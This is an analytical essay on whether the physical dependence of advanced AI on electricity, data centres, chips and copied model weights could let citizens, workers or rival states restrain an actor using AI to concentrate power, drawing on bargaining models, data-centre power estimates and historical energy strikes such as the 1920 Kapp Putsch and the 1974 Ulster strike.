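# Infrastructure vulnerability as a check on those who control advanced AI

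## How could infrastructure check those who control AI?

Advanced AI systems run on specialised computer chips in data centres, which need land, equipment, staff, constant cooling and a great deal of electricity. Some writers on AI and politics think this physical dependence could check the power of those who control the systems. If a company, faction or government gained control of the most capable AI systems and used them to escape the other limits on what it can do, citizens, workers or rival states might still restrain it by cutting off what its machines need, or by threatening to. Sceptics answer that electricity grids recover quickly, that AI sites have their own power supplies, that states guard them, and that a blackout hurts the public before it hurts anyone in charge.

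The company, faction or government in that supposition is the *controlling actor*. *Leverage* is the ability to win concessions by causing, or threatening, harm that the other side cannot easily avoid. Damage that cannot win concessions, such as a storm blacking out a city, is not leverage.

### Why rulers have needed other people

The idea starts from why people with power accepted limits on it in the past. In *The AI curse*, Holmes (2026) argues that workers, women, soldiers and dissidents won their rights by making it dangerous to exclude them, and that these rights lasted in part because the powerful depended on them materially. States that raised mass armies needed recruits and taxes, and so needed some consent. Industrial cities paid for sewers and clean water partly because disease spread from the poor to the rich. Henry Ford paid his workers five dollars a day because mass production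 needed customers.

Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, gives the same thought a more exact form. He counts a group as empowered if it has a say in the political order of its state, and he proposes a rule for when that happens:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has political power if and only if its members can act together and can either fight or withhold work that others need. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were poor, scattered and illiterate, so they could rarely use this as leverage. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used to organise. Modern voters seldom threaten violence, but they can coordinate, and they can stop the economy by withholding their work.

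An obvious objection is that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming less democratic. Borretti replies that the material part of the economy stays vital however few people work in it. Services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, yet strikes in the rest of it can still paralyse the country. He admits that he does not much like this reply, because it is hard to falsify. It predicts no loss of freedom until machines have replaced the last dockworker. The longer history does not fit neatly either, since gunpowder armies displaced mounted knights centuries before most Europeans could vote. Dependence on ordinary people seems to make political rights easier to win and harder to revoke, but it probably does not produce them on its own.

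### How AI could end that need

Borretti argues that every term in the formula fails for ordinary people if AI runs the factories, drives the trucks and fights the wars. He grants that mass unemployment may never come, since jobs may move into care, teaching, hospitality and craft, where customers pay for the human presence. But people in those jobs would have little to withhold, just as a strike by all podcasters would have no effect. Armed drones would outmatch citizens with rifles, and cheap machine intelligence would let a state assign the equivalent of a skilled analyst to watch each person, so that people could not organise resistance.

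Revolutions have also relied on human guards changing sides, because a crowd rarely defeats an army outright. As the crowd grows, some soldiers and officials defect because they expect the regime to lose, and each defection makes the next one safer. Replacing these people with machines that obey one chain of command would prevent such defections.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Extreme power concentration* that leaders of large projects have had to convince many people that their aims are good, or at least tolerable, because the projects needed so many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. An AI workforce would remove the need to convince them. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that researches global problems and careers, Hadshar said that people without jobs cannot strike. She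 also said that a government that cancels an election today risks serious harm to its own country, but she could not see what it would have to lose once AI did the work and staffed the army.

Hadshar finds it more plausible that elections continue than that they are cancelled, with a small group deciding foreign policy, investment and what people read while candidates compete over the size of state handouts. Qureshi, who interviewed her, doubted that anyone would roll back political rights that people had campaigned for decades to win, and pointed out that retired and unemployed people already vote. Hadshar agreed that values matter but wanted a firmer protection than the goodwill of whoever ends up in charge.

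Both Holmes and Hadshar compare the danger with the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. Norway is the standard counterexample. One explanation is that its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money came. Another, which Hadshar offers, is that Norway depends less on oil, which supplies about 30 per cent of its state revenue, compared with about 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. If the share matters, there is no reassuring precedent for an economy that earns nearly everything through AI. These are rough figures given in conversation, and a handful of countries is too few to settle which explanation is right.

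The change may also be gradual. Hadshar accepts that manual workers may gain bargaining power for a time, because AI could take over desk work well before it can do manual work, and citizens could use that period to strengthen their institutions. Borretti thinks institutional inertia is the most likely reason his prediction might fail. A hostile population can also make land hard to hold, whatever weapons the government has, and mines, roads and power lines run through places where people live.

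### What AI still depends on

Automation may free those who control AI from relying on soldiers and clerks, but it makes them rely more on machines, which sit in particular places and consume particular resources. Holmes lists land, water, electricity and local permission among the things the industry cannot make for itself.

Four parts of this system matter most. *Compute* means the chips, and the processing they do, that companies use to train and run AI systems. *Data centres* house the chips. The *power grid* is the network of power stations, lines and substations that delivers electricity to data centres and everybody else. *Model weights* are the stored numbers, produced by training, that make up a finished AI model. Because weights are data, their owner can copy them to another site. A data centre that loses power stops computing, but the model survives wherever a copy exists and can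 run again once somebody finds enough chips and electricity.

AI data centres have so far been getting larger. *All Watched Over (2026)* contrasts this trend with the 1970s, when hobbyists turned expensive mainframes into small personal computers; AI developers have instead raised performance by adding compute, data and power. Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs projected American data centres would be 45 gigawatts short of power by 2028, roughly the output of 45 large nuclear plants. Such a shortage strengthens whoever allocates electricity, but it also gives AI companies a reason to build supplies they control themselves.

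### The five premises

The claim that infrastructure gives opponents leverage over a controlling actor is really a chain of claims. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The controlling actor's power runs through AI.
2. That AI depends on exposed infrastructure, meaning infrastructure that people outside the actor's control can withhold or disrupt.
3. The actor's opponents are able to interrupt it.
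4. The interruption costs the actor more, and lasts longer, than the actor can bear.
5. The opponents can credibly offer to stop in return for concessions.
6. Therefore the opponents have leverage over the actor.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the premises are surely not independent, but the conclusion can still be rather weak even if each premise is plausible.

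A simple bargaining model shows what each premise contributes. Let D be the loss that an interruption would cause the actor, and K the value that the actor places on whatever its opponents demand. Let p be the chance that the actor suffers the loss if it refuses, and q the chance that it suffers the loss even after giving way. A calculating actor gives way only when

(p − q) × D > K

The first two premises are reasons to think D is large, and the fourth is that D is large enough relative to K. The third is about p, and the fifth is about q.

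The first premise can fail if a government has a loyal human army and police. It may use AI for planning and surveillance, but its soldiers would still be in place after a week without data centres. The premise can also stop holding after a seizure of power. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a state by persuading other forces not to intervene. An actor who needed AI to take power might then rule by ordinary means.

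The second premise weakens as the actor becomes less dependent on others. *Backup power*, from batteries and generators, keeps a site running when the grid fails. *On-site generation*, a power plant that supplies the data centre directly, can partly or wholly replace the grid. Copies of the model weights let work resume at another site. The extreme case is a self-sufficient AI economy, in which AI and robots maintain, defend and expand their own power and chip supply without human workers, so outsiders have nothing left to withhold.

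Borretti's second condition also applies to the third premise. People can withhold electricity instead of labour, but they still have to act together, and the surveillance that would defeat a general strike would also defeat most campaigns of refusal. The actor may also have *redundancy*, meaning spare capacity or duplicate sites that take over when one part fails, so opponents might shut something down without interrupting anything important.

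The fourth premise concerns who bears the loss, because an interruption works as leverage only if the loss falls on the actor. A general blackout stops hospitals, shops and water pumps along with data centres, and the data centres may have better generators. Public suffering also puts little pressure on the actor in the case that motivates the whole argument, who no longer depends on ordinary people. If the loss falls mostly on the public, it may turn them against the actor's opponents. The size of the demand matters too. An actor might accept a rule on electricity prices or an outside audit in exchange for a reliable supply. An actor bent on permanent control, or one that expects prison after giving way, will put a very high value on K and endure a great deal of disruption.

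The fifth premise is necessary because, if opponents cannot promise to stop, q equals p, the left side of the inequality is zero, and no amount of damage will win a concession. The promise has to be believable, and the people who make it have to control everyone who might otherwise keep doing damage.

An opponent might want to delay the actor rather than bargain. Interrupting infrastructure could do this without the opponent having to make an offer or the actor having to believe it. But the loss would have to last, or recur until some other limit on the actor takes hold.

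### Four forms of interruption

Opponents could interrupt the supply in four quite different ways, and the premises bear on each of them differently.

*Lawful refusal* comes from the bodies that grant permits and connect buildings to the grid. It includes *curtailment*, an order or agreement that makes a large user cut its electricity use for a time. The fifth premise poses little difficulty here, because a council that can refuse a permit can also grant one on conditions. Refusal also has public support. In a Gallup survey of March 2026 that Holmes cites, 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, and 48 per cent of all respondents were strongly opposed. The think tank Brookings (2026) describes the dispute over data centres as a fight about whether democratic institutions or the owners of AI infrastructure will exercise power.

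But the power to refuse permission gives leverage only while the builder needs that permission. Holmes points out that a determined government could take land by compulsory purchase, overrule local planning, or invoke emergency powers over the grid. Developers can also overcome a refusal through the courts. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important (2026)* describes a Michigan township of 3,000 people where officials voted against a data centre, the developers sued, and the settlement let the project go ahead. Refusing a permit also mostly affects sites that do not exist yet, so it can slow an actor's growth without affecting the systems already running.

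*Strikes* by the people who build, supply and run the system are closest to the older kind of leverage. Jacobin's *Workers Have a Secret Weapon Against the AI Build-Out* (2026) argues that workers who make gas turbines and power transformers could gain bargaining power over technology companies, because the construction boom depends on their products. A union can make the kind of offer that the fifth premise requires, because it has recognised negotiators and can state its terms, and its members can go back to work. A manufacturing strike, like a refused permit, first delays new capacity, while a strike by grid or data-centre staff would affect running systems sooner. Either kind of strike gives workers leverage only as long as the work needs people, which the argument about automation puts in doubt.

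*Sabotage* is deliberate damage to equipment or systems to stop them working. When a private group commits it, the third and fifth premises are in tension. A small secret group needs less coordination than a national strike and may escape notice for longer. But its secrecy also makes it hard to bargain with, because the controlling actor cannot tell who speaks for the group or whether conceding would end the attacks. Nobody elected the group, and the people who lose their electricity have no say in its demands. An attack may also help the controlling actor by giving it a reason for emergency powers and tighter surveillance.

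Another state has far greater means to attack or threaten infrastructure, and its diplomats can negotiate. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which states refrain from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Threats between states carry a risk of war that planning disputes do not. The check would also serve the rival government's interests, so that government may settle for a share of the technology, or for limits on how the actor uses AI abroad, without weakening the actor's hold over its own citizens.

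## How much does advanced AI depend on the power grid?

The largest AI data centre has enough computing equipment to draw more electricity than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW.

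These numbers are rough. Epoch AI infers them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle, the leading site, could therefore have 740 MW or 1,450 MW, and the order of the top three is uncertain. The ranking counts only the power used by computing equipment at full capacity. For the big cloud companies, cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at peak, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW. A site running below capacity draws less.

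*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) gives lower figures for the same sites. It takes eleven sites from an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, so its estimates are not an independent check. They are useful mainly for showing how small these sites recently were. New Carlisle was then at 751 MW and Colossus 2 at 279 MW. With an allowance for overheads, the eleven sites ranged from about 215 to 856 MW.

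Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated earlier growth to 9,000 MW for the leading system in 2030. Reaching that would require a fourfold increase within about two years of Fairwater's completion, and builders may not find that much electricity in one place.

Nobody disputes that AI needs this much electricity. How vulnerable this makes those who control the AI depends partly on how many sites there are and who owns them.

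### Few owners, many sites

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and most of it is in one country, but it is spread across many sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, use computing hardware owned almost entirely by cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1,900 MW at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's at about 1,400 MW. OpenAI disclosed its own figure, but the Anthropic figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors and deserves more suspicion. A developer that tried to use its models to escape other limits on its power would need the cloud companies to keep the machines on, and those companies could cut off its access without touching the grid.

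Most of the world's AI runs on American electricity, according to three counts. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of data, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share at 15 per cent in 2025, but it counted only large computing clusters. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about an eighth of the world total, because it includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet.

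Even the largest campus holds a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million, so the largest campus would hold about 3.5 per cent. That share may rise slowly, because the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, somewhat faster than total compute has grown.

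A single developer's compute can be much more geographically concentrated than the industry's. Epoch AI's estimates imply that one leading developer had roughly two-fifths of its compute on one campus at the end of 2025. A shutdown that barely reduced the world's total compute could therefore still hurt a particular company. Epoch AI has argued that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers, so replacement capacity exists, but it would be hard to obtain because demand for chips exceeds supply and other customers hold the contracts. A government willing to requisition private data centres could displace those customers.

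### What stops when the power stops

The damage from a power cut depends on whether the site is training a model or running one. *Training* is the long computation that produces the model's weights. Thousands of chips work in step, so the whole run usually halts if part of the site loses power. But operators regularly save a *checkpoint*, a record of the weights and of the point the run had reached, and they can restart from the latest one. If power fails at a random moment, the run loses on average half the interval between checkpoints, or about thirty minutes of work if it saves every hour. It also loses the time that the site is down and the time it takes to restart.

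A short power outage adds little to the length of a training run. Clancy and Naugle found a median training time of 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, among 13 notable models of 2025 for which the figure was known. A two-day outage would have made a run of that length about 3 per cent longer. Repeated outages are worse, and if each one came before the operators could restart the run and save new progress, the run would never finish.

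*Serving* a model, also known as inference, means running the finished weights to answer requests. Users notice an interruption at once. Each request is short, however, and software can send it to another site that has the same weights, provided that site has room. Suppose that all the sites together are using a share u of their capacity, and a fraction f of that capacity disappears. The remaining sites can carry the full traffic only if

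u ≤ 1 − f

Clancy and Naugle assume that chips used for serving run at 40 per cent of capacity on average. The system could then lose 60 per cent of its capacity and still answer everyone, compared with only 10 per cent if average use were 90 per cent. These averages overstate how much capacity the system can lose, because requests bunch at certain hours and an operator needs spare capacity for the peak.

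An actor short of computing capacity can also choose which uses to cut. Clancy and Naugle estimate that training accounts for nearly 70 per cent of recent AI data-centre capacity, a share they expect to fall over the next five to ten years. If the chips were interchangeable, an actor that lost half its compute could suspend training and keep serving every user, and the loss would only delay its next model. Some chips suit one job better than the other, so switching them would be less efficient than this calculation assumes. If the actor still fell short, it could cut off the public before it cut off its own police and army. This makes it much harder to use an interruption as leverage, because the last uses the actor would give up are the ones that keep it in power.

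Running AI models for users may also become harder to interrupt as the work spreads across more sites. In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, a policy paper for Carnegie Mellon University, Krejsa expects this work to move from giant remote sites to smaller ones closer to users. Krejsa worries that this gives attackers more targets, but it would also make each site matter less.

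### How long a site can run without the grid

Large data centres usually have both batteries and diesel generators for backup power. The batteries take over instantly and typically last for minutes, long enough for the generators to start. Sites commonly store enough fuel for a day or a few days, and regular deliveries can keep the generators running longer, although owners buy them for emergencies and not for months of continuous use. Backup power has to run the cooling as well as the chips, which overheat quickly without it. Some builders may decide that a site used only for training does not justify the cost of generators for its full load, because checkpoints limit how much work is lost in an outage.

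Accidents in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest collection of data centres, have shown that many of them can disconnect at once when the grid falters. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a transmission line faulted and about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid simultaneously. *Incident Review Large Load Loss*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that the customers' side had initiated the disconnection and that grid operators had not anticipated it. Bauer (2025), in the NERC presentation *Data Center Event*, attributed the whole loss to data centres, at about 60 connections that each dropped between 2 and 85 MW.

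These sites' own protective equipment detected a voltage disturbance and disconnected them, as it is designed to do. This left the grid with more power than it could use. Its frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz against a standard of 60, and its voltage also rose, so operators had to step in to lower the voltage. Power Magazine points out that a data centre's own log would record none of this as a problem, which is why the industry took so long to treat it as one.

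Larger drops have followed. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reported that about 1,800 MW of load dropped off the grid in February 2025. About 3,800 MW dropped off on 22 July 2026, and *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) called this the largest such transfer that PJM, the operator of the biggest American grid, had experienced. PJM traced it to a mechanical failure that took one line out of service. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that sensors detected the disturbance from Washington to Chicago, and that regulators were already studying ways to manage such sudden drops.

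In all three cases, the data centres disconnected from a disturbed grid while households stayed connected, which counts against the idea that opponents could restrain AI by disrupting the grid. However, grid records do not show whether every computer inside kept working. A brief disturbance also tests only the switch to backup power, which is easier than running on it for weeks. Many of northern Virginia's data centres do ordinary cloud work, so a site built for training may respond differently.

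A data centre needs on-site generation to keep running through a longer separation from the grid. Gas turbines, gas engines or fuel cells can supply it for years if fuel keeps arriving and somebody maintains the machines. Many builders have promised to supply their own power, but 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* notes that a skilled builder can finish a data centre in under a year, while building enough new generation to power it could take a decade.

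A decade looks like the pessimistic end of the range for gas plants. Malik, a journalist who interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, describes data centres that already run gas engines and turbines. Malik also reports that the company Joulent is developing a 2,670 MW AI campus in West Texas with the oil company Chevron. The campus should start receiving power in 2028, a year later than it might have. Data centres have begun to move off the grid but have a long way to go, since the 3,800 MW that dropped off in Virginia in July 2026 had all been coming from the grid.

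Off-grid plants have also been less dependable than their owners hoped. During training, hundreds of thousands of chips can start and stop together, so a large site's power demand can rise or fall within seconds by as much as a town uses. According to Malik's sources, these swings have worn out some batteries in months or even weeks, broken parts in small gas engines and cracked turbines. One unnamed person who helps finance data centres said some were running only about 80 per cent of the time, although investors had assumed they would run around the clock. That estimate may describe only the worst sites.

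Engineers can reduce the problem with batteries, capacitors and flywheels, which smooth the flow of power. Some operators also fill gaps in the workload with dummy calculations to keep demand steady, although this wastes electricity. Several specialists told Malik that builders in a hurry had not installed enough smoothing equipment. The problem is therefore more likely to delay a site's independence from the grid than to prevent it.

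Malik's sources put the revenue lost during breakdowns at anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. At $100,000 a minute, a day's outage would cost $144 million. That is a large loss for a company seeking profit, but a faction that expected to gain control of a country would probably consider it small.

### Why a model survives the loss of its site

Copying a model's weights to another site is quick and cheap. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would occupy two terabytes. That fits on a single commercial drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in about 27 minutes. If the original site then lost power, an actor with a copy elsewhere would lose only the use of that site's chips and any unsaved training progress.

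The leading developers already keep copies of their models in several places in the ordinary course of business. In 2026 OpenAI rented its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Epoch AI lists Amazon, Google and others among the companies that supply Anthropic. Serving customers from these companies' data centers requires copies of the weights there. An actor obsessed with secrecy might keep fewer copies, because a rival could steal any of them, but one extra copy in a well-guarded store would be enough to preserve the model.

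An actor that loses a site can run less AI. If it relied on AI to do the work of a million officials and half its chips stopped, the AI might do the work of only half a million until the actor found more chips. How much leverage this gives its opponents depends largely on how soon it can restore the lost capacity.

### How quickly growth replaces lost compute

Chips usually survive a power cut and can resume work when the electricity returns. Physical attacks can destroy them, however, and Iranian strikes damaged data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. The worst case for the actor controlling the AI is therefore a permanent loss of chips, which it can make up for only by adding new capacity.

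Suppose an actor has capacity C and permanently loses a fraction f of it. It keeps (1 − f)C. If the remainder then grows by a factor g each year, the actor is back at its old level after t years, where

(1 − f) × C × gᵗ = C

and so

t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g

The latest figure for g comes from Epoch AI, which reported in November 2026 that AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, growth would replace a 10 per cent loss of capacity in about 40 days and a 50 per cent loss in about 265. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both rates give similar recovery times.

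| Share of compute lost | Recovery if g = 2.5 | Recovery if g = 2.6 | Recovery if g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 days | 40 days | 32 days |
| 50% | 276 days | 265 days | 212 days |
| 90% | 917 days | 880 days | 704 days |

The formula assumes that the loss happens once, that the actor's capacity grows as fast as the world's, and that the actor can find buildings and electricity for the new chips. It also assumes that growth continues at its recent pace. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Another weakness is that the figure of 2.5 describes growth in quarterly additions. Total capacity grows at the same rate only after additions have grown steadily for some time.

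The least obvious assumption is that an actor with half the compute will add only half as much. That would be reasonable if it paid for new chips out of what the old ones earned. But chip factories do not slow down because a data centre has closed, and a rich company or a government could keep buying at the planned rate. In that case it adds C(gᵗ − 1) in t years whatever it has lost, and recovery takes only

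t = ln(1 + f) / ln g

With g = 2.6, it takes about 155 days to recover from a 50 per cent loss and about 265 days to recover from a total loss.

The estimate could also be far too optimistic. If the opponents who shut down the sites could also stop the actor from connecting new ones or buying chips, g would fall to 1 and the actor would never recover through growth. An interruption is therefore far more serious if it blocks new capacity than if it affects only existing machines.

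Returning to the old level of compute does not undo all the damage, because the actor's rivals keep growing while it rebuilds. Under the first formula, an actor that loses half its compute stays about nine months behind where it would have been. A rival that started at the same size and lost nothing has twice as much compute for as long as both grow at the same rate. An actor in a race with another state might find that intolerable, while one that needed compute mainly to watch its own citizens might not care.

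### The slower dependence on chips and heavy equipment

The supply of new chips depends on a long industrial chain, and no AI developer controls all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on the supply of the most advanced processors, computer memory, and the packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

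Krejsa points out that China makes most of the world's batteries and controls much of the supply of power electronics. An American company that leaves the grid may therefore no longer depend on its local utility but rely more on Chinese factories for power equipment.

Cutting off an actor's chip supply would work slowly, because the chips already installed would keep running. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the actor could replace none, it would still have half of them after about six and a half years. It would fall behind its rivals much faster. If it started level with a rival whose capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, and added nothing itself, it would have only 38 per cent of the rival's capacity after one year. A chip embargo therefore threatens an actor's lead over other states long before it threatens what the actor can do at home.

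Heavy electrical equipment, such as large transformers and gas turbines, constrains AI in much the same way. Manufacturers build much of it to order, and buyers can wait years for delivery. A shortage delays new sites and can extend repairs at a damaged one from days to many months. Sites already running need replacements only when equipment breaks.

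## Has cutting off power or fuel ever forced a government to give way?

Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal miners gained political power in the late nineteenth century partly because they could cut off the fuel that everyone else relied on. Until then, most energy had come from wood, crops, wind and water, which were spread across the countryside. Coal came from a few districts and travelled along a small number of canals and railways. Large numbers of workers had to gather at the junctions of these routes, and at certain moments they could slow or stop a country's energy supply.

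Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike at about three times the average rate for major industries, and their strikes lasted much longer. Mitchell attributes this militancy partly to miners working in pairs with little supervision, which gave them an independence they wanted to defend. Their strikes were effective because factories, trains and offices far from the mines ran on coal. After a wave of German coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned a hard-line social policy and supported labour reforms. Mitchell argues that decades of threats to the coal supply helped push industrial owners and their political allies to accept welfare programmes and universal suffrage.

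Oil weakened this power. Underground pressure pushes oil to the surface, so it takes fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of what railwaymen and stokers used to do. Tankers can change destination at sea, so when a strike closed one oilfield, a company could supply its customers from another. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree, whose single trunk workers could block, and the oil network to an electricity grid, where the flow can take another path. After the Second World War, American planners sent scarce steel to the Persian Gulf for a new pipeline, partly to undermine Europe's coal miners. AI companies can also move work when one data centre stops, so on Mitchell's reasoning their staff have less power than coal miners had.

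Oil workers could still stop the flow for a time. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut a pumping station for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. The strikers then marched on Baghdad, but the police trapped them on the way and their leaders went to prison.

The timing of Mitchell's story is suggestive, but it does not show that coal produced democracy. Norway mined almost no coal and gave nearly all men the vote in 1898. The Soviet Union had some of the largest coalfields in the world and, for most of its history, no free elections. The mass armies that Holmes emphasises grew during the decades Mitchell describes, so the two causes are hard to separate. Mitchell himself denies that a form of energy determines a form of government. Particular strikes offer an easier test of a more modest claim, that workers who can interrupt the energy supply can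 sometimes force concessions.

### A coup defeated in Berlin, 1920

In March 1920 German workers helped defeat a military coup within five days. Troops hostile to the new republic took control of Berlin on 13 March and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as head of government. The elected ministers fled. The trade unions called a general strike, which 12 million people joined, according to *The forgotten people power*, published by European Focus. By 15 March traffic had stopped and the city's electricity, gas and water had failed, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources. Kapp and the general behind the coup, Walther von Lüttwitz, gave up on 17 March.

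Senior civil servants also refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay his people. According to European Focus, the plotters had no common plan either. *General Strike in Berlin*, from the International Institute of Social History, says only that the strike contributed to the coup's failure, which is probably the most anyone can claim.

The blackout was also incomplete. The artist Käthe Kollwitz wrote in her diary on 17 March that the western districts had electric light thanks to emergency technical staff (*Käthe Kollwitz on the Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*, German History in Documents and Images). It therefore seems unlikely that the blackout alone defeated Kapp, who had soldiers but almost nobody else willing to run the country for him.

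The elected government returned, and only one of the plotters ever stood trial. The unions still stayed out until 22 March to press further demands, including the removal of the defence minister. In the main industrial regions, the strikes went on until the government sent in the army, whose loyalty the coup had put in doubt. The longer strike weakened the democratic government, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Morgan Philips Price on Workers' Councils and the Kapp Putsch*.

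### An elected executive brought down, 1974

In Northern Ireland, power workers used the same kind of refusal against an elected government. In January 1974 unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland, began governing the region together in a shared executive. Many unionists objected to sharing power, and even more objected to a planned Council of Ireland that would have given the Republic a say in the region's affairs. On 14 May the elected assembly voted 44 to 28 against a motion condemning both arrangements. That evening the Ulster Workers' Council, a new body of Protestant workers, announced a general strike.

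At first the strike was weak almost everywhere except in the power stations. CAIN's *Chronology of some relevant events prior to the UWC strike* records that many people went to work as usual on 15 May, but four-hour power cuts began across the region that morning. By lunchtime several large factories had closed because they had no electricity, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. By the sixth day, electricity generation had fallen to about a third of normal.

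The British government had thousands of soldiers in the region, but on the fourth day of the strike ministers learned that the army could not run the power stations on its own. They could not rely on the workers who opposed the strike either. At a station near Derry, about 40 per cent of the staff, most of them Catholic, were still turning up. But Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers* reports that John Hume, the minister of commerce, was warned that if those workers were allowed to carry on, another station in a loyalist area would close down completely.

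The strikers never cut off everything, so they could increase the pressure gradually. They published lists of essential services, issued permits for petrol and kept some electricity flowing. When the army took over 21 petrol stations on 27 May, the strike leaders responded by telling workers to stop helping with essential services and announcing that a major power station would close at midnight. Brian Faulkner, who headed the executive, wanted Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible, to open talks. Rees refused, and on 28 May Faulkner and his unionist colleagues resigned, which ended the executive.

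Fear also kept people at home, because loyalist paramilitary groups blocked roads and threatened workers. The historian Gordon Gillespie explains in History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike* that these groups handled roadblocks and intimidation separately from the strike committee so that the workers and politicians on it could deny responsibility. On the third day of the strike, loyalist bombs killed 33 people in Dublin and Monaghan, although Gillespie thinks the bombings had remarkably little effect on events in the north.

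The strikers also had much public support. In the British general election that February, unionists opposed to the agreement had won 51 per cent of the region's vote and eleven of its twelve seats, while unionists who supported it had won 13 per cent. The executive was an elected government that had lost much of its backing, so both sides could claim a democratic mandate.

Most other loyalist strikes failed or achieved little. Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* attributes the 1974 strike's success mainly to deep alienation among Protestants, followed by support from workers in electricity, gas and petrol distribution, and a shambolic government response. A strike in February 1973 had led to widespread violence, which many unionists condemned. When loyalists tried to repeat their 1974 success in 1977, the power workers declined to join and the strike failed. Control of electricity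 therefore looks close to necessary for the 1974 victory, but it probably would not have been enough without public support.

The strikers brought down the government but did not get the new assembly elections they had demanded. Support for the strike began to fall once Faulkner resigned, and its leaders called it off the next day. London resumed direct control of Northern Ireland, which did not have another power-sharing government until 1999.

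### How the British miners won, and then lost

The British state learned from its defeats by the coal miners. In January 1972 the miners went on strike over pay and picketed power stations and depots, so the electricity industry struggled to move the coal it already had. Stocks were running low by the end of the month, according to Swansea University's *The Strike (part two)*, and on 9 February the government declared a state of emergency. A court of inquiry then recommended large pay rises, including £6 a week for underground workers, and the miners settled after about seven weeks on strike.

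Britain's coal miners began an overtime ban in November 1973, just after war in the Middle East had sharply raised the price of oil, the main substitute for coal. At the end of the year the Conservative prime minister, Edward Heath, limited most of industry to three days' electricity a week. The socialist newspaper the Morning Star reports that 885,000 people registered as unemployed for the idle days. A full strike followed in February 1974, and Heath called an election on the question of who governed Britain. He won more votes than Labour but fewer seats, and the Labour minority government that replaced him settled with the miners. The miners forced a crisis, but a slightly different distribution of votes would have left Heath in office.

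In February 1981 the threat of a miners' strike forced Margaret Thatcher's government to give way. Plans to close mines leaked, some miners walked out, and the government abandoned the closures within a week. Vinen (2019), in *A War of Position?*, explains that coal stocks would not have lasted long. He also corrects the popular story that Thatcher came to power with a plan to crush the miners. Ministers thought they would probably lose a strike, and they began to build up coal mainly to deter one. One official even suggested exaggerating the size of the stocks.

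Preparation took about three years and was expensive. The government paid to move surplus coal to power stations, and it treated railwaymen, steelworkers and electricians generously to make them less inclined to help the miners. Jones's *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat* describes quiet purchases of land for extra coal and the conversion of power stations to burn oil as well. In March 1983 an official told Thatcher that they had glimpsed "the prospect of indefinite endurance". BBC News' *Thatcher wanted troops to move coal in miners' strike* reported that ministers also considered using troops to move coal, but officials called this a "formidable undertaking".

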